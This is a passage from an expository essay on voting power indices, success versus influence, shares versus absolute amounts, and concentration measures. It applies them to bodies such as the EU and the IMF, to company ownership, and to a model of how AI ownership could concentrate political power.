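Here xᵢ is what member i gets from the agreement, dᵢ is what i would get if talks failed, and the weight wᵢ depends only on the voting rule. If the members are dividing a sum of money and get nothing without a deal, each member's share of the money equals its share of the total weight. One further condition makes the weights equal to the Shapley–Shubik index. This justifies the index as a measure of prize shares better than Shapley's original conditions did, although anyone who rejects that condition can use other weights.

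A member succeeds when the result goes its way, either because its vote was decisive or because of luck, Barry's term for cases where the result would have gone its way regardless. Penrose's definition of voting power links success to decisiveness, so if everybody votes by coin flip, a member's chance of success and its Banzhaf measure can each be calculated from the other. Laruelle, Valenciano Llovera and Martínez Rico (2004), in *Success versus decisiveness*, proved that this link holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. When some members tend to agree with each other, a member can succeed often while having no influence.

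Even when voters decide by coin flip, success contains information that the Banzhaf measure leaves out. Laruelle and colleagues compared three voting rules for an EU of 25 countries: one from the Treaty of Nice, one from the convention that proposed reforms to the EU after 2001, and one from the Spanish government. The results for Malta, the smallest country, were as follows.

| Rule | Any proposal passes | Malta gets its way | A proposal Malta supports passes | A proposal Malta opposes fails |
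|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 3.6% | 50.3% | 3.9% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 14.8% | 50.9% | 15.7% | 86.1% |
| Convention | 22.5% | 51.8% | 24.3% | 79.4% |

Moving from the Nice rule to the convention's rule raises Malta's Banzhaf measure from below 1% to above 3%, but it also raises the chance that the other members impose a proposal Malta opposes, from about 3% to about 21%. A government that mainly wants to protect its sovereignty should therefore prefer Nice. The Banzhaf measure cannot reflect this because, with independent votes, a member is equally likely to be critical whether it votes yes or no.

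### A river and a grant

Suppose a city, two towns and a village run a joint council. The city has four votes, each town has two and the village has one, and a proposal needs six of the nine votes. The city can win with either town. The village is never critical, for the same reason that Luxembourg never was in the early European Economic Community. The other three members are in the same position as the players with 50, 49 and 1 votes, so the Banzhaf measures are 3/4 for the city, 1/4 for each town and 0 for the village. The Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3 for the city, 1/6 for each town and 0 for the village.

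The council first votes on several measures to protect a river. The city, the eastern town and the village draw their water from the same stretch of it and always want the same thing. Since the city and the eastern town have six votes together, the village gets its way every time. It has complete success but no influence, and it would lose any vote on which it disagreed with the other two.

A villager without a vote would also be pleased with the river. *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction* (van den Brink and Steffen, 2012) would call this satisfaction instead of success, because success requires trying to bring the result about. The two always coincide for voters in an ordinary simultaneous vote, but they can differ when some people never get the chance to act.

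The council then receives a grant of $12 million, which any coalition with six votes can divide as it likes. The eastern town is critical to a coalition with the city, which would fail if the town left, but the city could then turn to the western town. If the eastern town asks for $2 million, the western town can offer its votes for $1 million, and the eastern town can then ask for even less. One of them may end up selling its votes for almost nothing. The village gets nothing because, as Machover explains, the other members of a coalition have no reason to pay someone they can win without.

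The Shapley–Shubik index gives each town an expected share of $2 million, but the bargaining need not end there. If the towns agreed to act as one, the city could do nothing without them, and the index would give them a combined expected share of $6 million.

### Which notion fits which decision

If the winners can exclude the losers from the gains and divide those gains as they choose, the analyst should estimate shares of the prize. If the result affects everyone, the analyst should measure influence over the outcome.

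The Banzhaf measure, which captures influence over outcomes, usually suits elections because ballots are secret, voters cannot change the list of candidates, and the losing side has to live under the same government. The exception is when parties divide up ministries after an election, since they are then sharing a prize.

Budget bargaining is most like dividing a prize when members can amend the budget and direct money to particular regions or groups. The Shapley–Shubik index is then a reasonable first estimate of each member's share, but the analyst should check it against how the committee has actually divided money. The Banzhaf measure fits better for a single yes-or-no vote on a finished budget, or for spending on something like defence.

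Regulation calls for a measure of influence over outcomes, because a safety rule protects or burdens people whichever side they took. It helps to report the chance of passing a wanted rule separately from the chance of stopping an unwanted one, as in Malta's case. A company that wants no regulation, for example, needs only the power to block. If officials trade licences or exemptions for support, that part of the decision is a prize.

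**Income from AI** is money, so a share of the prize seems a suitable measure, but the Shapley–Shubik index can estimate people's shares only if they take part in the vote or negotiation that divides the income. If a few owners simply keep the profits, there is no vote or negotiation to analyse. The income people already receive isn't a measure of their influence either, since citizens living on a dividend from taxes on AI companies could, like the village, receive money without having any influence.

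An analyst should report both a group's share of AI income and its ability to change the rule that sets that share, such as a tax. If the group's share falls but its votes can still raise the tax, the group has suffered a relative decline. If its share holds steady but a few players become able to set the tax without its votes, influence has become concentrated, and income figures alone would not show this.

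## Choosing between shares and absolute amounts when total power grows

A share is an amount divided by a total, so it can fall because the amount shrank or because the total grew faster than the amount did. Indices that sum to 1 cannot distinguish the two cases. The distinction matters because there are good reasons to think the total varies.

### When total power can grow

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small, privileged class was gathering more and more of the power in America. Another sociologist, Talcott Parsons, replied that Mills treated power as a fixed stock, from which one group could gain only what another lost. Parsons thought power was more like wealth, which people have to produce before anyone can divide it. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) reviews the long argument that followed.

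Parsons compared governments to banks. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends the money to firms, and the economy grows. Citizens similarly commit to obeying a government and supporting its policies, and the government can then do things that nobody could do before. His example was the expansion of the federal government's economic role under the New Deal. He likened the McCarthyism of the 1950s to a run on a bank, because the accusations destroyed trust in government and so reduced the total amount of power. In this account, one side's gain equals another's loss only when politics is purely routine.

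The distinction between collective and distributive power goes back to Parsons's reply. Collective power can grow for everyone at once, but distributive power can't, because when one group's lead widens, another group falls further behind. However, Read, drawing on the international relations scholar David Baldwin, points out that two parties can both become more able to influence each other. For example, two countries that begin trading heavily can each do more damage to the other by stopping. Dahl's M would rise in both directions, though the balance between the two countries can't shift in favour of both.

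Collective power can grow without benefiting the people who make it possible. *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* (Domhoff, 2012) places collective power first in human history and distributive power much later. The sociologist Michael Mann applied Parsons's idea to the first states, which appeared around 3000 BC. These states could do far more than earlier societies, but Mann speculated that most people outside the elite lost out because they could no longer leave. Read complains that Parsons never explained how more power for the whole system reaches individuals or smaller groups. He compares this to an economist who can track GDP but can't say anything about median household income. Read is right, so a measure of total power can't replace figures for each group.

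### From 40 of 100 to 80 of 400

Suppose a group holds 40 of a society's 100 units of a resource such as money. Some years later it holds 80 of 400. Its amount has doubled, but its share has fallen from 40% to 20%. Everyone else's combined holdings have grown from 60 units to 320.

The absolute amount measures what the group can do alone against a fixed obstacle. If a flood wall costs 60 units, the group couldn't pay for it before and now it can.

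The group's share indicates how it will do when other people use their resources against it. If each unit is a vote and a simple majority decides, the group used to need 11 of the other 60 votes (18%) to win, and it now needs 121 of the other 320 (38%).

A group's share can also rise while its absolute amount falls. If a collapse like the one Parsons described left the group with 30 of 50 units, its share would rise from 40% to 60%. It would then win every vote, but its units would cover only half of the wall, down from two-thirds.

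These comparisons require units. Money, votes and computing capacity have them, and probabilities such as the Banzhaf measure can also be compared over time. Power in general has no unit, so anyone who claims that "total power" has quadrupled needs to specify which resource grew.

### Contests where only the share matters

Doubling both everyone's votes and the quota changes no result. Land works similarly because its area is fixed. If everyone spends the same fraction of their money on land, a group with 40% of the money ends up with 40% of the land, however much money there is. In the example, the group's money doubles and its land halves.

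The outcome of a legal dispute depends a lot on how one side's lawyers compare with the other's. If the chance of winning equalled a side's share of the legal spending, a side that spent 40 units against 60 would win 40% of cases, and one that spent 80 against 320 would win 20%. In real courts, the law and the facts count too. Bringing a case also has a minimum cost, so someone who goes from having no lawyer to having one gains a great deal, even if the opponent goes from ten to forty. For lawsuits, the share matters most once both sides can afford to take part.

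Status is the purest case of relative power. Thomas Hobbes described glory as a feeling of having more power than one's rival, and two rivals cannot both have more power than each other. Some scholars extend the point to all relations between states. Robert Gilpin held that when two states both grow richer, the political effect depends on which gains more. Read replies that this follows only if a state's power in peacetime depends on its chances of winning a future war. Military force is often irrelevant in trade disputes or dealings between allies.

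Even in a pure contest, a group's own share is not quite enough to judge its prospects. Suppose a single plot of land goes to the highest bidder. A group with 40 units of money loses to a single rival with the other 60. If the group instead has 80 units and faces 32 rivals with 10 each, it wins, even though its share has halved from 40% to 20%, because the rest of the money is divided among many rivals.

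### What rescaling removes

Voting gives an exact version of the problem. Suppose nine voters have one vote each and vote by coin flip. Under majority rule, a voter is decisive when the other eight split four to four, which happens in 70 of 256 combinations, or 27.3% of the time. Under unanimity, she is decisive only when all eight others vote yes, which happens in one of 256 combinations, or 0.4% of the time.

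When nine voters have one vote each, every voter's Banzhaf index is 1/9 under both majority rule and unanimity, and so is the Shapley–Shubik index. The nine Banzhaf measures add up to 2.46 under majority rule and 0.035 under unanimity. That sum is the average number of voters who could change the result by switching sides, and rescaling the measures to add up to 1 removes this information. Napel notes that the rescaled figure no longer has any meaningful interpretation as a probability.

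Coleman supplied the missing quantity. He defined the power of a body to act as the share of all possible combinations of votes that pass a proposal:

A = ω / 2ⁿ

Here ω is the number of winning coalitions and n is the number of voters. Coleman also defined two measures for each member. The power to prevent action is the fraction of winning coalitions in which the member is critical. The power to initiate action is the fraction of losing coalitions that the member could turn into winning ones by joining. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) shows that a member's Banzhaf measure equals twice the member's power to prevent action multiplied by the body's power to act.

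| Yes votes needed, out of 9 | Banzhaf index | Banzhaf measure | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Body's power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 50% |
| 6 | 11.1% | 21.9% | 43.1% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 0.4% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The index is the same in every row. The absolute measure varies, but it has the same value in the first and last rows, although their rules are opposites. Under the first rule, any one member can pass a decision and almost nobody can prevent one. Under the last, unanimity, any one member can block a decision and hardly any pass. An analyst who reports the absolute measure therefore also needs the body's power to act.

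An example from Felsenthal and Machover shows a member's share of power falling while the absolute amount rises. Three committee members decide unanimously while a fourth has no vote. The fourth then gets a vote, but three votes are still enough to pass a proposal. Each original member's share, the Banzhaf index, falls from 33.3% to 25%, while the absolute amount, the Banzhaf measure, rises from 25% to 37.5%. Everyone can gain because the committee's power to act rises from 12.5% to 31.3%. However, the original members lose their vetoes, since the other three can now pass a proposal over any one member's objection.

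Felsenthal and Machover call it an error to compare rescaled indices across voting rules as if total power were fixed, and they admit making this error in earlier work.

The United Nations Security Council shows how much the total can matter. Coleman found that its original rules nearly immobilized it and that enlargement made things worse. If an abstention counts as a no, 57 of the 2,048 possible vote combinations (2.8%) passed a proposal under the original rules, which required seven votes from 11 members, including all five permanent members. After enlargement to 15 members, with nine votes needed and the same five vetoes, 848 of 32,768 combinations (2.6%) passed one.

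At the International Monetary Fund, the Americans originally wanted major decisions to need four-fifths of the votes. They held about a third, so they could have blocked any of these decisions. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that the rule would reduce America's power to make changes as much as it increased its power to prevent them. The Americans got their supermajorities. Leech found that in 1999 the United States held 17% of the votes but had considerably more power than that over ordinary decisions. For the special decisions that need 85% of the votes, its power to prevent action was total, but every other power figure for the leading members, including the United States, was close to zero.

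### Gains that not everyone can have

Coleman also worked out when a person gains by joining a bloc. A member's influence is their chance of being decisive inside the bloc multiplied by the bloc's chance of being decisive in the wider vote.

Suppose three of the nine voters agree to settle their position by majority and then vote together. Each is decisive inside the bloc half the time, when the other two disagree. The bloc is decisive in the full vote 78.1% of the time. Each member's influence is therefore 39.1%, up from 27.3%, while each of the six outsiders drops to 15.6%. The body's power to act stays at 50%, so the members gain influence even though the nine together can do no more than before.

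The outsiders can respond by forming two blocs of three. Each bloc is then decisive half the time, and each voter's influence is 25%. The first bloc had an advantage while it was the only one, but with three blocs every voter has slightly less influence than when they all voted separately. Each voter's share is 1/9 both before any blocs form and after all three do, so the share doesn't show this loss.

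### Reporting the share, the amount and the total

In practice, it is best to publish the share, the absolute amount and the total together. For a resource that adds up, such as money, any two determine the third, but readers who see only one will often guess the others wrongly. For voting, the equivalents are each player's index, each player's Banzhaf measure and the body's power to act. Sums of money also need adjusting for inflation, because a growing total may otherwise reflect only rising prices.

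Estimates of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, show how much the choice matters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures compute in units equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI had about 0.4 million units at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, while the world's stock tripled to about 20 million.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
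|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Everyone else | 6.3 million | 18.3 million |
| World | 6.7 million | 20 million |
| Everyone else's share | 94% | 91.5% |

The rest of the world's compute almost tripled over the year, but its share fell as OpenAI's grew. The absolute amount is the better guide to whether outsiders can train a model of a given size, while the share is the better guide to whether they can outbid OpenAI for the next batch of chips.

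The share is also less certain than the absolute amount, because it depends on the choice of total. The 20 million units are chips that manufacturers had sold, some of which were not yet running. Epoch AI puts the number in operation at about 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.7 million units are 8.5% of the chips sold, but 11% or 14% of the chips in operation. Comparing shares between two years requires the same kind of total for both.

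Small differences in growth rates compound quickly. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year, while the world's total triples. After five years they would have more than 80%. Everyone else's share would have fallen from 80% to about 16%, but their compute would have grown roughly 48-fold because the total would have grown 243-fold. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive and doubts that such growth could last without a dramatic acceleration of the economy. If the total grew more slowly while the two companies kept expanding at the same rate, their share would rise even faster and everyone else's compute would grow much less.

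## Treating a whole society as a voting game

Figures for money or compute show what each player has, but not which groups could get their way without the others. A simple voting game lists those groups. In a council or company, written rules determine which groups they are. A society has no roll call or quota, so anyone modeling one has to decide who the players are, what they are deciding and which combinations of them would succeed. Two careful people can make these choices differently and get very different shares of influence for the same country.

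### A society of five players

Suppose a country has five players: a ruler, the owner of its most capable AI systems, the army, the officials who run the state, and the workers. The ruler wants to carry out some policy, say a new tax. The policy can go ahead only if the ruler and at least three of the other four players cooperate, because the state can work around a refusal by only one of those four.

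The Shapley–Shubik index is each player's probability of completing a winning coalition when the five join in random order. The ruler does this by arriving fourth or fifth, which happens in two-fifths of all orders, so the ruler's index is 0.40. The other four have equal shares of the remaining 0.60, or 0.15 each.

Now suppose AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, clerks and labourers. The ruler and the owner can then carry out any policy together, but neither can do so without the other. Whichever of them joins later completes the coalition, so each has an index of 0.50 and the other three players have zero. Wealth plays no part in this calculation. The workers may earn as much as before and the army may keep all its tanks, but they can no longer block a policy by refusing to cooperate.

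The outcome is milder if the state can still run the old way. The ruler then needs either the owner, or the army, officials and workers all together. The ruler completes a coalition by arriving after the owner, which happens in half of all orders, or by arriving fourth with the owner last, which happens in one order in twenty, so the ruler has 0.55. The army, officials and workers have 0.05 each, because each completes a coalition only by arriving fourth with the owner last. The owner has the remaining 0.30.

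The table gives the Shapley–Shubik index for each player, with the Banzhaf measure in brackets.

| | Before AI | AI, no fallback | AI, with the old way as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.40 (31%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.55 (56%) |
| AI owner | 0.15 (19%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.30 (44%) |
| Army, officials and workers, each | 0.15 (19%) | 0 (0%) | 0.05 (6%) |
| Who can stop the ruler | Any two of the other four | The owner alone | The owner with any one of the other three |

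The fallback helps the ruler as well as the workers, because it weakens the owner's power over the state. The ruler therefore has a reason to keep soldiers and officials who could manage without AI, while the owner has a reason to let their skills lapse.

All these numbers come from the assumed rule. For example, much of the ruler's original lead depends on the assumption that the other four cannot act without the ruler. If they could, any four of the five players could carry a decision, and each would have an index of 0.20. Giving the ruler a veto doubles the ruler's index, and the modeller makes that choice before looking at any data.

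### One game for each kind of decision

A single list of winning coalitions rarely suits every decision. Suppose removing the ruler requires the army and either the officials or the workers, while the owner has no effect. This is the same game as the one with 50, 49 and 1 votes. The army's Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3, the officials and the workers have 1/6 each, and the owner has 0. The army therefore looks four times as strong as the workers in deciding who rules, but no stronger than them in deciding a tax.

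The two games also affect each other, since a ruler who fears removal will be careful about taxes. Felsenthal and Machover point out that one can join simple games into a composite game, in which the result of one vote counts as a vote in another. This works well when formal rules link the games, as between the houses of a parliament. No formal rule links the fear of a coup to decisions about taxes, so it is usually better to report the two games side by side than to merge them with an invented rule.

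### Individuals or blocs

The five-player model treats the army as one player, separate from the ruler. If the army always obeys, the two should be modeled as a single player who needs two of the remaining three. The ruler's Banzhaf measure then rises from 31% to 50%, the sum of the ruler's and the army's earlier measures. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) show in *Annexations and Alliances* that the combined measure always equals this sum when one player takes over another's votes. This equality need not hold when three or more players merge.

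Intuitively, taking over another player's votes should never make a player weaker. The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index both satisfy this condition, but the Banzhaf index does not, a failure called the "bloc paradox". Suppose a parliament has a party with 6 votes, a party with 5 and five independents with one vote each, and a decision needs 11 of the 16 votes. If the largest party absorbs one of the independents, its Banzhaf index falls.

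| Largest party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 6 | 7 |
| Banzhaf measure | 51.6% | 53.1% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Banzhaf index | 47.8% | 47.2% |

The party can now change more results, but each of the four remaining independents is critical twice as often, once in 32 combinations instead of once in 64. The total of all the measures therefore grows faster than the party's own measure, and the party's share of the total falls. A ruling party's Banzhaf index could therefore fall each time it absorbed a small rival, which is another reason to report the measure beside the index.

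Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, think the usual way of posing the problem is confused, because when two players start acting together, their behaviour changes but the voting rule does not. A modeller can therefore keep them as separate players and make their votes agree. This is often more realistic for an army or a party, where discipline is strong but not perfect.

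A bloc's power index also doesn't convert easily into an index for each member. In 1959 the political scientist William Riker studied whether French deputies gained power by changing parties. He divided each party's Shapley–Shubik index by its number of deputies and found no sign of a gain. Leech and Leech (2004), in *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, regard the study as inconclusive, partly because that division is wrong. They cite Guillermo Owen's results for the US Electoral College. Dividing each state's index by its population makes an Alaskan four times as powerful as a Californian, but the correct calculation makes the Californian twice as powerful.

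The Banzhaf measure is easier to calculate for a member of a bloc, because the member's measure inside the bloc can be multiplied by the bloc's own, as Coleman did. If a million workers settle their position by majority and each flips a coin, one worker is decisive within the bloc about once in 1,250 votes. Multiplying that by the bloc's measure of 19% in the country before AI gives the worker about one chance in 6,700 of being decisive in the country. But this assumes the workers have a way to agree on a position, such as a union or a party. Without one, they are a million small players, and a different model fits them better.

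### A few large players in an ocean

Lloyd Shapley worked on such games with several colleagues from about 1960. Milnor and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games II*, modelled a vote in which a few major players control a sizable share of the votes and infinitely many tiny players hold the rest. They called the tiny players an "ocean" to suggest a complete lack of order or cohesion.

Suppose one large player holds a share w of the votes, with w below one half, and the ocean holds 1 − w. Half the votes are enough to win. Everyone arrives in random order, and t is the fraction of the ocean that has arrived before the large player. The ocean has then brought t(1 − w) votes. The large player completes a majority if these fall short of one half and its own votes close the gap:

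t(1 − w) < 1/2 ≤ t(1 − w) + w

Solving for t, the large player is pivotal when t lies between (1/2 − w)/(1 − w) and (1/2)/(1 − w). The distance between these limits is w/(1 − w). Since w is below one half, both limits lie between 0 and 1, and the large player is equally likely to arrive at any point, so the distance is also the probability:

φ = w / (1 − w)

A player with 20% of the votes is pivotal when t is between 0.375 and 0.625, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 25%. The index is 67% for a player with 40% of the votes and 5.3% for one with 5%, barely more than its share.

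The Banzhaf measure gives a very different result. If the people in the ocean vote by independent coin flips, and there are enough of them, almost exactly half vote yes. A player with 20% of the votes then faces an ocean split about 40% to 40%, and decides the outcome. Its measure tends to 100% as the ocean grows, and the same holds for any fixed share, however small. In a country of a million voters, an organised group of 10,000 would decide practically every vote, and a group of 1,000 would decide 68% of them.

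Changing the rule also affects the two results differently. If a proposal needs 65% of the votes, the 20% player and half the ocean together have only 60%, so nothing passes and the player's Banzhaf measure drops from 100% to 0. The Shapley–Shubik index stays at 25%, because the range of t in which the player is pivotal moves up but stays the same length.

A player's power also depends on whether it has a rival. If two players hold 20% each and a proposal needs 51%, then under coin-flip voting each can pass a proposal only with the other's support, so each has a Banzhaf measure of 50%. Each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 22%. If the same 40% is split 30 to 10, the larger player has a Banzhaf measure of 100% and the smaller has 0%.

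The British companies Leech studied fit this model quite well, since most have a few large shareholders among thousands of small ones. At the insurer Sun Life, the largest shareholder had 22% of the votes and the next largest only 3.5%. The largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index was 28%, and its Banzhaf index was at least 98%. At the retailer Liberty, two shareholders held almost 23% each, and the Banzhaf index of the larger was only 20% to 23%. Investors and researchers usually treat a 20% stake as enough to control a company when nobody else has a comparable one, so the Banzhaf figures are more believable here.

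In *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, Leech (2010) concludes that voting power comes to match vote shares when votes are widely spread, and that having many voters isn't enough. Leech compared two companies with many small shareholders. At Aurora, where the largest stake was 2.9%, both indices were close to the shareholdings. At Conder Group, the largest holder had 35% of the votes and 92% of the power on the Banzhaf index, while the second largest had 12.5% of the votes and 0.3% of the power. A country with 50 million voters and one dominant party is more like Conder than Aurora, so vote shares may be a poor measure of power there.

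### Winning coalitions in states and companies

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), is the best-known attempt to count the people a ruler needs. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. A leader with $100 million can give 100 supporters a million dollars each, but ten million supporters would get only $10 each. Leaders with small coalitions therefore tend to reward loyalty with private favours, while those with large coalitions do better by providing things everyone can use, such as roads and schools.

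In the five-player country, the number of allies the ruler needs falls from three to one once AI can replace the others. According to the theory, spending on the public should then fall and favours to the owner should rise. However, the four scholars measured coalition size by scoring each country from 0 to 1, not by counting members. They added a quarter for each of four features: a civilian government, competition for the top office, a recruitment process open to outsiders, and competitive political participation. AI could make the army and the officials dispensable without changing any of these, so the score could stay the same while the real coalition shrank.

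Company law makes winning coalitions easier to identify, because every company has votes and a quota. But companies own one another, so control has to be traced through networks of owners. Abeltino and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Rafael La Porta and colleagues followed each chain of owners upwards, treating any stake above a fixed threshold, such as 20%, as control, until they reached an owner whom nobody else controlled. Stefania Vitali and colleagues, who required a majority stake, found that 737 holders, about 0.6% of all shareholders, had accumulated control over companies with nearly 80% of the revenue of the world's transnational corporations.

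A newer method, the Network Power Index, applies Shapley and Shubik's reasoning to the whole network. A computer puts the shareholders in random order, adds up their votes until they pass the threshold, and treats the shareholder whose votes cross it as the controller. It traces that control along the ownership chains, repeats the process many times and averages the results.

Different rules give very different results for a shareholder with 49% of a company whose other shares are scattered. A majority threshold gives this shareholder no control, a 20% threshold gives full control, and the ocean formula gives 96%. Abeltino and colleagues add that the Network Power Index neglects intermediaries, such as large asset managers, who pass control along without being its final owners. If such managers hold people's savings, a modeller must decide whether the votes belong to the savers or to the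 managers, the same kind of decision as with Ben's newcomers.

### Rules or behaviour

Garrett and Tsebelis had broader objections to power indices than the one about the Mediterranean governments. According to Felsenthal and Machover, the main ones are that the indices cannot handle the complicated dealings between the EU's institutions and that they ignore what the members want. Garrett and Tsebelis would count only coalitions of members with adjacent positions. In the five-player country, that might exclude a coalition of the AI owner and the workers who stand to lose their jobs.

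Felsenthal and Machover use composite games to answer the point about institutions. They agree that the indices leave out preferences, and say that this is intentional. An a priori index is calculated from the rule alone, which it treats as an "empty shell". A constitution's writers should not fit it to the wishes of whoever holds office that year. Preferences also differ by subject, so Britain and Spain may be far apart on fishing but close on something else. Anyone measuring actual power should add information on preferences to the same model and use the a priori figure as a benchmark.

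Felsenthal and Machover find a method by Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt promising for this. It assigns each player a preferred policy and calculates the average distance between that policy and the outcome. A player's power is the proportion by which this distance is smaller than it would be for someone without influence. Felsenthal and Machover proved that this measure equals the Banzhaf measure if nothing is known about preferences and there are only two possible policies. They admit that choosing realistic preferences is hard.

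An example by Laruelle and Valenciano shows how much preferences can matter. A large right-wing party has two votes, three small left-wing parties have one each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. If each party votes by coin flip, the large party is decisive 75% of the time and each small party 25%. But suppose the three small parties always vote together and against the large one. They support half of all proposals, which pass, and oppose the other half, which fail. Any one small party could reverse the result by switching sides, but the large party never could, so it has no influence despite having the most votes.

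Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip assumption on real elections. If voters flipped coins, a place with 100 times as many voters would have winning margins a tenth as wide in percentage terms. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the curve that best fits the state results implies margins about half as wide for a state with 100 times as many voters. Elections to American legislatures and national elections in Europe gave similar results.

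This happens because voters across a whole region or country swing together. Gelman and colleagues checked this by removing the national swings from the presidential results and shuffling congressional districts at random between states. The margins then followed the coin-flip prediction almost exactly. They conclude that Penrose's square-root rule is unfair to large places, and that giving each place votes in proportion to its population is roughly fair.

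Common swings also change the results for the ocean. Suppose the ocean's yes vote averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Large player's share of the votes | Decisive if the ocean flips coins | Decisive with common swings | Decisive if every split is equally likely (Shapley–Shubik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 99% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 73% | 11% |
| 2% | 100% | 16% | 2% |

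The coin-flip result holds for the 20% player but breaks down for the 2% player. Even the 20% player is decisive much less often if opinion leans one way, and only 69% of the time if the average yes vote is 60%.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, by contrast, reports an experiment in which people holding blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the participants' actual power, while other indices and plain vote shares did not. But the experiment reduced or eliminated political forces other than vote trading, so it supports the indices only in the setting they were designed for.

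Gelman and colleagues accept judging a rule without reference to particular parties, but they argue that the general assumptions should still be right on average. They also argue that giving every voter equal weight does not require giving every combination of votes equal weight. This is persuasive for elections, which have plenty of past results to learn from. For a new council without such a record, treating votes as coin flips remains the better default.

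The defence that the indices describe rules and not behaviour is much weaker for a whole society, because there is no written rule to describe. Assuming that the ruler needs three of the other four players already assumes that soldiers and officials would sometimes refuse, and that their refusal would matter. Calling a coalition winning is therefore a factual claim that needs evidence, such as the record of past strikes and coups. In the five-player country, the workers' index is 0.05 if the state can still run without the owner's systems and zero if it cannot, and the most direct test would be to switch those systems off for a week.

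## Computing concentration from a list of shares

An analyst can measure concentration using only a list of each player's share of some resource, without judging which groups could get their way, as modeling a society as a voting game requires. The arithmetic is short, but the same change to the list can raise one common measure and lower another.

### Four measures of one company

Suppose four people own 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a company. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentages:

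HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared percentage shares. For a company whose four owners hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the stock, it is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The maximum is 10,000, for a single owner. With holdings written as fractions, the index is 0.30, which is the probability that two shares of stock picked at random, with the first put back before the second is picked, belong to the same owner.

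The effective number of owners is 1 divided by the HHI in fractional form. Here it is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, so the company is as concentrated as one with that many equal owners.

If one owner buys out another, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Merging the 20% and 10% stakes adds 400 points, and merging the two largest adds 2,400. Competition authorities use this increase to screen mergers.

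The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares, so this company's top-2 share is 70%. It is easy to understand but doesn't show how the leaders compare with each other. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) describes an industry in which one firm has 50% of sales, three have 10% each and twenty have 1% each. Its top-4 share is 80%, the same as if the four leaders had 20% each. The HHI is 2,820 in the first case and 1,620 in the second.

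The Gini coefficient measures inequality. Its formula ranks the owners from the largest, with rank 1, to the smallest, with rank n:

G = 1 + 1/n − (2/n) × (1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + n × pₙ)

Here p is each owner's share as a fraction. For the company, the bracket equals 2.0, so G = 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25. If all the owners had equal stakes, G would be 0 regardless of how many there were.

That last property is why the economist Albert Hirschman wanted a different measure. In a 1945 book on national power and foreign trade, he argued that concentration often means "control by the few", which can result from unequal holdings or from a small number of holders. He squared the shares, added them and took the square root. Orris Herfindahl reinvented the index without the root in 1950, for a dissertation on the American steel industry, and mentioned Hirschman in a footnote.

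### When the measures disagree

The table shows what happens to the four measures after three changes in the company's ownership.

| Change | Shares (%) | HHI | Effective number | Top-2 share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 70% | 0.25 |
| The two smallest owners merge | 40, 30, 30 | 3,400 | 2.9 | 70% | 0.07 |
| Each owner leaves the stake to two heirs equally | 20, 20, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 1,500 | 6.7 | 40% | 0.25 |
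| Ten newcomers buy new shares and get 1% each | 36, 27, 18, 9, and ten with 1 | 2,440 | 4.1 | 63% | 0.68 |

When the two smallest owners merge, the HHI rises because there are fewer owners, while the Gini coefficient falls because the remaining three have nearly equal shares. When ten small owners arrive, the HHI falls by almost a fifth because there are more owners, and the Gini coefficient nearly triples because most of them own very little.

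Some researchers on power would rather count such arrivals as an increase in concentration. Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, consider five states with equal power, joined by ten states with 0.1% each. The HHI barely moves, from 0.200 to 0.196, although the original five are now a privileged third of the system. For their own work on the major powers from 1816 to 1965, they preferred an index that adjusts the HHI for the number of states, N:

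CON = √[(HHI − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

CON runs from 0, when all states are equal, to 1, when one state holds everything. For the company, it rises from 0.26 to 0.43 when the ten newcomers arrive, but falls from 0.26 to 0.10 if instead the two smallest owners merge. It is 0 both for two equal superpowers and for a hundred equal states. CON therefore measures inequality and is a poor guide to whether a few players can decide without the others.

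The HHI has the opposite weakness, because adding players who hold nothing leaves it unchanged. If five people share all the power in a country equally, the HHI is 2,000 whether they rule a thousand people or a billion. An analyst who uses it for a society should therefore also report how many people hold no share.

### Why square the shares?

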